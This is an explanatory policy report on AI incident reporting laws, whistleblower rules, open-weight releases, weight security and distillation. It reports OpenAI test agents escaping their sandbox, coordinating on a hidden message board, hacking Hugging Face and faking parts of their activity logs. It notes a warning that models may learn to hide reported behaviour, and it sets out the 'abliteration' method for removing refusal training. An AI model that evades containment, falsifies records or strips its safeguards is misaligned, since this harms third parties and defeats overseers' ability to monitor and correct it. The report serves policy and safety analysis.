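| Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | Notice reached the government on 10 September | 84 days to notice |
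| Anthropic's models at three organisations | From April | Anthropic disclosed the breaches in July | About three months to publication |
| OpenAI's agents on a German website | May | Reuters reported the case in September | About four months to publication |
| Google's test | May | Google confirmed it in September | About four months to confirmation |

Hugging Face was the first to reveal the attack on its systems, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Anthropic revealed its own cases. Reuters exposed the German case, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

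#### How OpenAI missed the warnings

The Hugging Face case is the best documented, largely because OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. OpenAI says the first warnings came in May. Around the 26th, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found that agents had reached the internet without permission.

A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after another alert, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline, reported a flaw to the software's maker the next day and resumed testing on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July incident didn't know about the message board or understand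 its importance.

Agents were back on the internet by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face three days later. After Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI asked it on 17 July, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, another internal alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. On 20 July the two companies compared their findings and realised that they might be investigating the same attack.

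Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it told Hugging Face within a day and the public the day after. But this was 23 days after the June alert. The attack hadn't happened yet in June, so OpenAI couldn't have warned Hugging Face about it then, but stopping the tests and investigating properly might have prevented it. OpenAI now plans to set rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and who can halt a test or notify those affected.

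A reporting deadline would have done little about this failure, because the people who could have acted on the early signs didn't have the same information as the people who saw them.

#### The outside investigation

OpenAI released the details in stages. At a security conference on 5 August, it first described how the agents had worked together, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Its technical report appeared three weeks later, alongside an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents had found the message board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

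Wijk and colleagues covered only 26 June to 13 July, so they left out the warnings in May and OpenAI's response after the attack. Mission Local reports that they also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. They stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. That assurance supports their findings about the agents' behaviour, but readers can learn little from them about the company's.

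METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions they should cover, such as whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months, and suggests a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

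#### Incidents that stay secret

Nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents are missing from the table. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* warned that the silence of companies such as Google DeepMind and Meta didn't mean they had nothing to report. Meta disclosed a case within days, and Google confirmed its own in September.

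When reporting is voluntary, the companies that disclose the most incidents may therefore look the most dangerous. They are punished for disclosing, at least in the press, while a company that keeps quiet may never be questioned.

### What California requires

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The legal text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, includes four kinds:

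- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to produce that behaviour

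Theft alone doesn't count as the first kind of incident. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model, the company wouldn't have to tell California under this definition unless someone was hurt.

#### Deadlines and the start of the clock

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The initial report is short and, according to Counsel Stack, contains the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether the incident involved internal use. The developer may amend the report later.

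The law counts the 15 days from when the incident is discovered, although the California State Assembly committee's analysis described them as running from the incident itself. A company that monitors its models badly can therefore take months to find an incident and still report it on time. In the Medicare case, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 3 July if the developer discovered the access on 18 June, but the 84-day delay could have been lawful if it first learned of the access in September.

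The law also doesn't define "discover", so it's unclear when the 15-day reporting period starts. If the break-in at Hugging Face had been reportable and the period started when OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August. If the agents' earlier escapes had been reportable too, those reports could have been due as early as 10 June, 15 days after a team first noticed the problem. A company could argue that it hadn't discovered an incident until someone senior understood it, which would reward it for keeping senior people uninformed.

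#### Which cases would have been reportable

On the available evidence, probably none of these incidents had to be reported under SB 53. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local reports that the law didn't cover the Anthropic, Meta and German cases either. The Medicare access and Google's test would each be reportable only if it led to death, injury or catastrophic damage, or involved the kind of deception the law describes.

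The Hugging Face case comes closest to being reportable under the deception rule. Soon after the attack, Arnold and Llerena (2026) considered each part of the rule in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought it unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or simply used every means available. METR's later finding that agents had faked parts of their activity logs makes deception more plausible. The finding appeared after Snow's statement, so the state should look at the question again.

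KQED interprets the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's narrower interpretation fits the text better. The law excludes tests designed to produce the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skills in a closed environment, not to see whether agents would attack a real company.

The hardest requirement to meet is a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the attack hurt nobody and did limited financial damage. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which could help a prosecutor argue that the risk had increased. But an attack on one company's servers is far less severe than the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage that SB 53 addresses.

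New York and Illinois use the same definition as California, so a developer with nothing to report in California will usually have nothing to report in the other two states.

#### What happens to the reports

The public can't obtain incident reports under California's public records law. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an anonymized, aggregate summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed.

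If no company files a report, the first summary could leave out every case in the table. Legislators couldn't tell from it whether the year had been safe or the definition was too narrow. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

#### Proposals to widen the law

According to the findings in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature's stated aim was to inform authorities promptly about "ongoing and emerging risks". A law that mostly requires reports after somebody has been hurt doesn't fit that aim well. Arnold and Llerena propose basing the duty to report on how much the government or the public would learn from an incident, including when it reveals an unexpected ability or a security failure. To keep the burden down, a company could send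 a simple notice first and a fuller report once it has the problem under control. They also want officials to have investigative powers, because nobody can list all the right questions in advance.

OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal to require companies to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but might miss the hijacking of a website that held nothing confidential. Monitoring helps outsiders only if the company has to report what it finds.

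A wider definition would produce more reports about minor events, and a small state office could miss an important one among them. That is a good reason to keep the first notice short and have officials ask for more only when they need it, but not to leave out an attack by 700 agents on another company.

### Whistleblowers

If a company says nothing, an employee may be the only person who can warn the authorities. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report specified dangers or violations to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over the employee or the problem. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices*.

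Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have protected any employee, contractor, board member or company officer. Amendments in early September 2025 limited protection to employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. San Francisco Public Press criticised this as a serious weakening, and found that American aviation, car and rail laws protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he couldn't recall the details of the late changes.

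The newspaper's comparison table goes too far in showing SB 53 as offering no protection before harm occurs. Covered employees can report violations of the law and, as the newspaper's article acknowledges, warn of a catastrophic danger in advance. But the criticism holds for lesser dangers. An engineer who noticed in May that OpenAI's agents had reached the internet might have had no protection, because SB 53 covers employees who manage models' risks, which isn't the same as training them. A colleague on a safety team would have been covered, but would still have needed to connect a few unauthorised web requests to a possible catastrophe.

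The whistleblower rules are broader than the reporting rules in one respect. Their own definition of a critical safety incident includes theft of model weights that causes property damage, according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*. An employee could therefore be protected for revealing a theft that the company had no duty to report.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, defends the narrower protection. He says companies feared that too many people would use the protection unfairly and expose trade secrets. SB 53 protects reports to officials and to people inside the company, so this argument is much weaker than it would be if the law protected leaks to the press or to competitors.

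The fear of losing money can also keep employees quiet. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told Congress that departing staff would lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. Public Press notes that SB 53 doesn't address this kind of threat. Protection against dismissal may not be enough for people whose shares are worth far more than their salaries.

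### Federal proposals

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four co-sponsors from both parties. It would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, points out that unauthorised access to weights, loss of control and deception of the developer would all be reportable even if nobody was hurt.

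Under the commentary's interpretation, loss of control includes any escape from a test environment, so OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face incident and probably its agents' earlier escapes. But the bill doesn't define the term clearly, and the commentary recommends that the bill's sponsors clarify it.

The bill would give Commerce no power to demand documents or testimony about an incident. It also has no whistleblower protection, which an earlier draft of the wider legislation included, so an employee could lose their job for using the official reporting channel. The bill would also override the reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois. Exchanging those laws for federal rules would be good for incident reporting if Congress kept the wider definition, but the states would lose their rules even if a court later struck down the federal ones.

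The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins in January. Wiblin sees signs that large majorities in both parties might support whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports to Congress. But President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. By Wiblin's count, Democrats will have at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so they would need up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 senators. Committees can hold hearings without the president's approval, and Wiblin wants them to question OpenAI's staff under oath about the July attack.

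The administration's Super Intelligence Force could collect reports before Congress acts, but without a law behind it, it would depend on companies' cooperation and the president's continued support. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created by presidential order to investigate major cyberattacks, had no power to compel evidence. In January 2025 the government dissolved it by memo while it was still investigating an attack on American telephone companies.

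### What AI can borrow from aviation

American aviation separates confidential reporting from accident investigation. Pilots and other staff can report near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details and shares the lessons. People who report promptly can usually avoid punishment for honest mistakes. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and has the legal power to demand evidence.

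AI developers could use the same division. An office that couldn't fine them would receive early reports of strange behaviour. OpenAI's May warnings would have suited that office, since nothing serious had happened yet and other developers could have checked whether their agents were behaving the same way. A separate body would investigate attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

Anonymity would be much harder to provide in AI than in aviation. Thousands of flights take off every day, so a report about a confused pilot needn't identify the airline. There are only a few frontier developers, so people in the industry could often guess which one had trained a particular kind of agent. Detailed lessons from AI incidents could also help attackers, while advice about a confusing runway sign usually doesn't.

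Immunity is also harder to justify for AI developers than for pilots. A pilot who reports a mistake is usually an individual worried about their job, while an AI developer is a company whose mistake may have harmed someone who deserves compensation. The government could promise not to fine developers that report early, but still let victims sue. That would probably bring in fewer reports than full immunity but be fairer to the victims.

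AI incidents can also be harder to detect than plane crashes. An AI agent can enter a system, copy some files and leave without the owner noticing, and it may have altered the records of what it did. The Canary Institute warns in its commentary that if developers train models to stop behaviour that gets reported, some models may learn to hide it instead. Fewer reports could then mean that the models had become safer or that they had become better at avoiding detection.

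## Publishing or withholding the model itself

Safety reports, confidential reviews and incident notices all leave the developer in control of the model. Some developers also publish the weights, so that anyone can download the model and test it. Others treat the weights as their most valuable secret, and some now also hide part of their models' output.

### What outsiders can do with the weights

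Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders repeat the developer's safety tests instead of relying on its report of the results. In August 2026 Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, released the weights of its GLM-5.3 model. By the end of October, CAISI, Anthropic, the security firm Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute had published tests of the model's hacking abilities without needing Z.ai's permission. The Japanese institute found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

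Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after the testers had told it not to, so it reached correct answers by breaking the rules, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. A developer might have left this behaviour out of its own report.

A downloaded model also stays the same. A company can update or retire a model it hosts, and then nobody can repeat earlier experiments on it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists this stability among the benefits of open models, along with safety research that needs the weights. With the weights, researchers can record a model's internal activity, change part of it and see what happens. With a closed model, they would need the developer's permission.

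Users can run an open model without its maker knowing, which keeps their data private and gives states without a frontier developer some protection against losing access to American models. Large models still need expensive hardware, though people can rent suitable machines. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each.

The weights reveal little about how the developer made the model. As Xinhua points out, companies that publish weights need not publish the training data, the full code or the training process. An outsider may therefore find a flaw but have no way to trace its cause.

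### Why nobody can reverse a release

A company that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, ban users, add filters and switch the model off. It permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights, because people can copy the files and run them on private machines.

Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, does survive publication, but users can remove it. One method, "abliteration", works roughly like this:

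1. The user gives the model some requests it refuses and some it answers, and records its internal activity for each.
2. The average difference between the two sets gives a direction, *r*, that accompanies refusal.
3. With *r* scaled to length 1, the user replaces each relevant table of weights *W* with *W* − *rr*ᵀ*W*. Those parts of the model can then no longer produce activity in that direction.

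Abliteration requires no retraining. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic used it to alter GLM-5.3 and found that the model refused less but could still do most of its normal tasks.

Attackers may not even need to alter the weights. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but anyone with the weights can check their result. Better refusal training would provide only limited protection. CAISI thought that GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models, but its parent agency,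 NIST (2026), warned that users who host an open model themselves can circumvent its safeguards.

Z.ai recognised some of the danger. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. It also had vetted security partners evaluate the model during that time, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The delay gave those partners only a short head start, since many of the flaws Mythos found had stayed unpatched for months.

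### Bostrom's case for partial openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom distinguished openness about source code, scientific results and data from openness about safety techniques, capabilities and an organisation's goals. He expected more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, since it spreads useful technology and lowers prices.

Bostrom's main worry was about the period when companies are close to very advanced AI. A company that is far ahead can slow down to work on safety. If it publishes its methods, competitors catch up, and it may no longer be able to take any precaution that delays its work or reduces performance. But openness also makes it harder for one company or government to monopolise the technology. Bostrom thought openness about safety measures and goals was probably good in both the short and the long term, but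 he was much less sure about openness about code and science.

Published weights are hard to classify under this scheme. They give competitors a capable model to build on, which makes the race closer, but the public learns nothing from them about the developer's plans. A company could instead keep its weights secret, publish its safety methods and goals, and achieve much of what Bostrom wanted from openness.

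### The marginal-risk argument

Bostrom considered openness as a general policy. Someone deciding whether to release a particular model needs a narrower comparison. In the marginal-risk argument, the risk of a release is the harm it would add to what attackers could already do with closed models, older open models, criminal tools and public information.

Counting every misuse of a released model would exaggerate the harm of releasing it, because some of those attacks would have happened anyway. Suppose criminals would carry out 100 successful attacks a year without a new model and 103 with it. They might use the model in 40 of the 103 because it is cheap and convenient, but its release has added only three. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out a procedure for assessing this added risk. It says assessors should name the threat, establish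 the existing risk and defences, show what the model adds, ask how easily society could defend against the added risk, and state their uncertainty and assumptions.

When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, attackers were already buying malicious models, jailbreak prompts and stolen access keys from one another. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Roye Bass of the security company Halcyon said attackers could now build their own versions with GLM-5.2. Another specialist in the article doubted that this would help them much yet, because a lot of AI-generated malware was poor and most attackers lacked the skill to use AI at scale.

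Closed models can be misused too, which a defender of open models could cite as evidence that attackers don't need open ones. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the agent's share of the tactical work at an estimated 80% to 90%. Anthropic was able to detect the campaign because the attackers were using its service. If they had run an open model on their own computers, no developer would have been watching. The marginal risk of an open model therefore includes losing a chance to catch attackers, even if the model is no better at hacking than a closed one.

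Assessing one release at a time can also miss risk that builds up gradually. Each new open model may pass the test because it is only slightly better than the last, and then become the baseline for the next. After ten such releases, attackers could have far better tools. Assessors could guard against this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open model of a year earlier.

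### What Kimi K3 added

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published the weights. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), is unusually useful for the marginal-risk argument because it compares the model with both the best open model and the best closed ones.

ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 software and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running its own code on the target, which the leading models reached for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

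The testers also had the model attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven.

These results suggest that Kimi K3 added something to what attackers could do with open models, but much less to what they could do with the best closed models if they got past the safeguards. For the comparison with closed models, the testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get the models with those safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

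The assessment has other limits:

- Kimi K3's overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone, because the way the model was hosted restricted which tests the institutes could run.
- The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers had deliberately left open. The testers also gave the model its initial access.
- One success in ten attempts is weak evidence about the true success rate. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%.

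An attacker can also try more than once. If the true success rate is 10% and attempts are independent, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. Good monitoring on a real network would probably detect the attacker long before the twentieth attempt, so the absence of alarms matters more than it might seem.

#### How quickly open models catch up

AISI estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks in mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI put less weight on the network result because it had fewer networks than short tasks. It also didn't try hard to get the best performance from the open models, so the real gap may be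 slightly smaller.

The open models were cheaper as well. A full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either of the two Anthropic models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would match the large jump in ability that Mythos Preview had shown in April. GLM-5.3 came close by August, about a month after Kimi K3 had offered some reassurance by failing to complete any exploit. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. NIST, using its own tests, estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems.

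Anthropic's researchers also gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about two known flaws, one of them recently disclosed in Chrome. The model combined them into a working exploit in eight hours for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. Users who haven't installed a patch by the end of the usual 45-day wait are now in more danger, because turning a published description into an attack has become cheap.

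The lag also gives a rough measure of Bostrom's worry, because a closed developer five months ahead of the best open model can spend at most five months on extra safety work before everyone has a comparable model. But AISI's figures don't show that openness narrowed the gap. Chinese companies may instead have improved their own research, or copied American models through the American companies' public services.

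### Keeping the weights secret

A developer that withholds its weights has to stop people from stealing them. RAND, an American research organisation, defined five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), based on the attackers each should withstand:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Several days and up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Skilled individuals looking for easy targets | Several weeks and up to $10,000 |
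| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months and up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in routine operations | 100 people, a year and up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion |

Some defences exploit the size of the files. If a company limits outgoing traffic from its servers to 10 megabytes a second, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy a one-terabyte model, which gives security staff a chance to notice. Higher levels of security require much more disruptive measures, such as networks with no internet connection.

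Developers reveal little about which security level they have reached. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) quotes a Google model card for Gemini 2.5 that claimed alignment with SL2, two levels below what RAND thinks necessary against routine state operations. Delaney and Acharya considered it impossible to say exactly where other companies stood. Security had already failed several times. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned about the design of its models, and in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's models.

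Publishing a company's security level would be less risky than publishing its defences, but it would still help a thief choose between a company at SL2 and one at SL4. A regulator could collect the levels in confidence and publish only whether each company met a required minimum, after giving those that fell short time to improve.

SL5 may be unnecessary for a model that open competitors will match in a few months, because a thief would gain only those months. This argument is weaker for models that companies keep for internal use. These may be well ahead of anything public, and a thief who used one to automate AI research could turn a short lead into a longer one. Delaney and Acharya think that SL5 is too expensive for any single company and that companies underinvest in shared security work because their competitors benefit from it too.

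#### Four ways to enforce security

RAND's later report, by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, draws on interviews and seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It compares four models:

| Model | How it works | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress makes standards compulsory for high-risk developers; officials inspect and can suspend operations | High | High | High |
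| Authorisation for federal use | Developers must meet standards to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium sets standards and certifies members | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own practices and get advice, intelligence and penetration tests | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are judgments, but the reasons for them are sensible. A company can ignore a certificate or stop selling to the government, and an organisation that wants volunteers has an incentive to ask less of them. Only the first model is likely to protect weights from a determined state. Mitch and colleagues don't recommend one model for all circumstances, but they think people who expect catastrophic risks from AI have reason to accept the heavier burden.

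#### Secrecy inside the company

Strong security also limits what employees can see. A company may divide its work into compartments so that people on one project can't open another's files, so a spy who recruits one engineer learns about only one project. The company may also vet staff before they join. Delaney and Acharya suggest that security clearances might be appropriate for key personnel, and Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers access to the government's vetting programmes.

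The same measures reduce the number of people who can notice wrongdoing. Suppose each employee who sees evidence of a serious problem has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 100 employees see the evidence, there is a 99% chance that at least one reports it. If only 10 see it, the chance falls to 40%.

Compartments can also split the evidence so that nobody recognises the problem. At OpenAI, one team knew in May 2026 that agents were using an improvised message board, but the leaders who handled the July attack didn't. This happened without strict compartments, which would make such failures more likely. Vetting can also deter employees from reporting problems if they fear that they will lose their clearance, and with it their career, for complaining.

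A company can keep secret work compartmentalised and still give a few people access to all of it. An embedded evaluator or a government inspector with a clearance could have this access, and employees would need to know that they may speak to that person about secret work. RAND's government-enforced model includes whistleblower reporting and protection, but the checks listed for federal authorisation and industry certification do not. Any regime that tightens secrecy should include them, because stricter security makes them more necessary.

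### Why developers hide a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic and OpenAI don't normally show users the raw text, partly because competitors could use it for distillation, which means training one model on another's output. A competitor sends a model millions of questions, records the reasoning and the answers, discards the bad ones, and trains its own model to reproduce the rest. The new model learns much more from reasoning that shows each step than from a final answer alone, which for a maths problem may be a single number.

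Distillation is legitimate with the developer's consent. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of covert distillation. It said that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges and that Moonshot had tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Anthropic attributed the campaigns using technical data that outsiders can't check.

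Anthropic argues for preventing rivals from copying models on safety grounds, since a rival can copy a model's abilities without building equally strong safeguards. That seems right, but the company would have a strong commercial reason to prevent copying even if there were no safety problem.

In the following months, Anthropic added several defences. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes "preserved thinking", which stops users from editing the conversation history to extract reasoning, and barriers that keep older models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. Preserved thinking applies to every API account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on several slightly older models it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

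Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims that early evidence shows a 90% to 99% fall in the data distillers collect. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that the company also banned tens of thousands of accounts and says its false-positive rate is below 0.1%. Even at that rate, the filter could block up to 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that the company now charges for some blocked requests, that several developers have had to change their software, and that the results come from Anthropic's internal evaluations.

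Outside researchers lose useful evidence when the reasoning is hidden. If a model gives a correct answer, the raw reasoning may show that it solved the problem, remembered the solution or noticed it was being tested. A summary may leave this out. Researchers sometimes change a step in the reasoning to see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the written reasoning probably didn't produce the answer. Restrictions on editing the conversation history could make that experiment impossible.

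Researchers can study the reasoning of open models, but what they learn may not apply to the most capable closed models. Developers could give approved researchers the raw reasoning text from closed models, with limits on how much they can download. Checking a few thousand examples for signs of deception takes far less data than training a competing model.

### What advocates and governments want

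Advocates of open models often worry about who publishes them. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report on American companies' use of Chinese models. In August 2026, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per unit of text. Uren finds the report's account of the security risks "a bit handwavy" and thinks the greater danger is that American developers fail to compete. He wants the United States to support its own open models.

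The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving leading developers the antitrust exemption they want, so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation, if they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. The marginal-risk argument supports this if the companies release models that existing open ones already match, since attackers would gain little. But users would then have less reason to switch from Chinese models, and the Manhattan Institute accepts that the range of models both safe enough and good enough may be narrow.

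Security specialists disagree about how urgent the problem is. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who has a commercial interest in the matter, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning about open models that nearly match the best at hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski, who do not sell models, think that attackers using AI still mostly exploit familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords. They consider open models a useful but politically exposed alternative to American services. If they are right, basic security would prevent much of the harm from AI models, whether open or closed.

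The US government treats American and Chinese open models very differently. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in August, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that its voluntary testing framework exempts open models. Xinhua, citing American media, says that only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities need testing before release, though officials might review an open model later if it made a breakthrough. But open models need testing before release more than closed ones do, because a company can withdraw a closed model that fails a later test but can't withdraw an open one. Testing an open model after release can only tell people what they already have to defend against.

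US officials have so far preferred to apply pressure over Chinese models rather than ban them. In November the administration was considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions over distillation in July, but the government had not imposed any. Bills in Congress would bar federal agencies or the Defense Department from using Chinese models. The defence bill would also cover models substantially derived from Chinese ones, which could be hard to enforce when a developer doesn't say which model it built on.

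The Chinese government has supported open development in general terms. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 called for international open-source communities. China's embassy in Washington responded to the disclosure proposal by saying that politicising trade and technology would "only stifle global AI advances", and that China would protect its companies' lawful rights. The embassy did not say whether developers should withhold models with strong hacking abilities. Z.ai's two-week delay was the company's own decision.

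## Export controls, allied access and international information channels

A government can cut off foreign users of a closed model, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for every customer, as Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported.

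### The June 2026 directive

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a published rule. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the letter relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies. The same section provides for an interagency process to identify such technologies. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the directive had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one.

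The United States had previously controlled chip shipments. In January 2025 the Biden administration also placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, in a rule that sorted countries into three tiers and gave 18 close allies preferential treatment. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the June letter went further by restricting access to a running model. Foreigners' use of American software over the internet had not generally counted as an export.

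The directive applied to people by nationality, wherever they were. US export law can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". Anthropic would therefore have had to check the citizenship of every user, including its American customers' foreign employees and its own foreign staff, which it could not do at short notice. Businesses that used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time, but Anthropic's other models stayed available.

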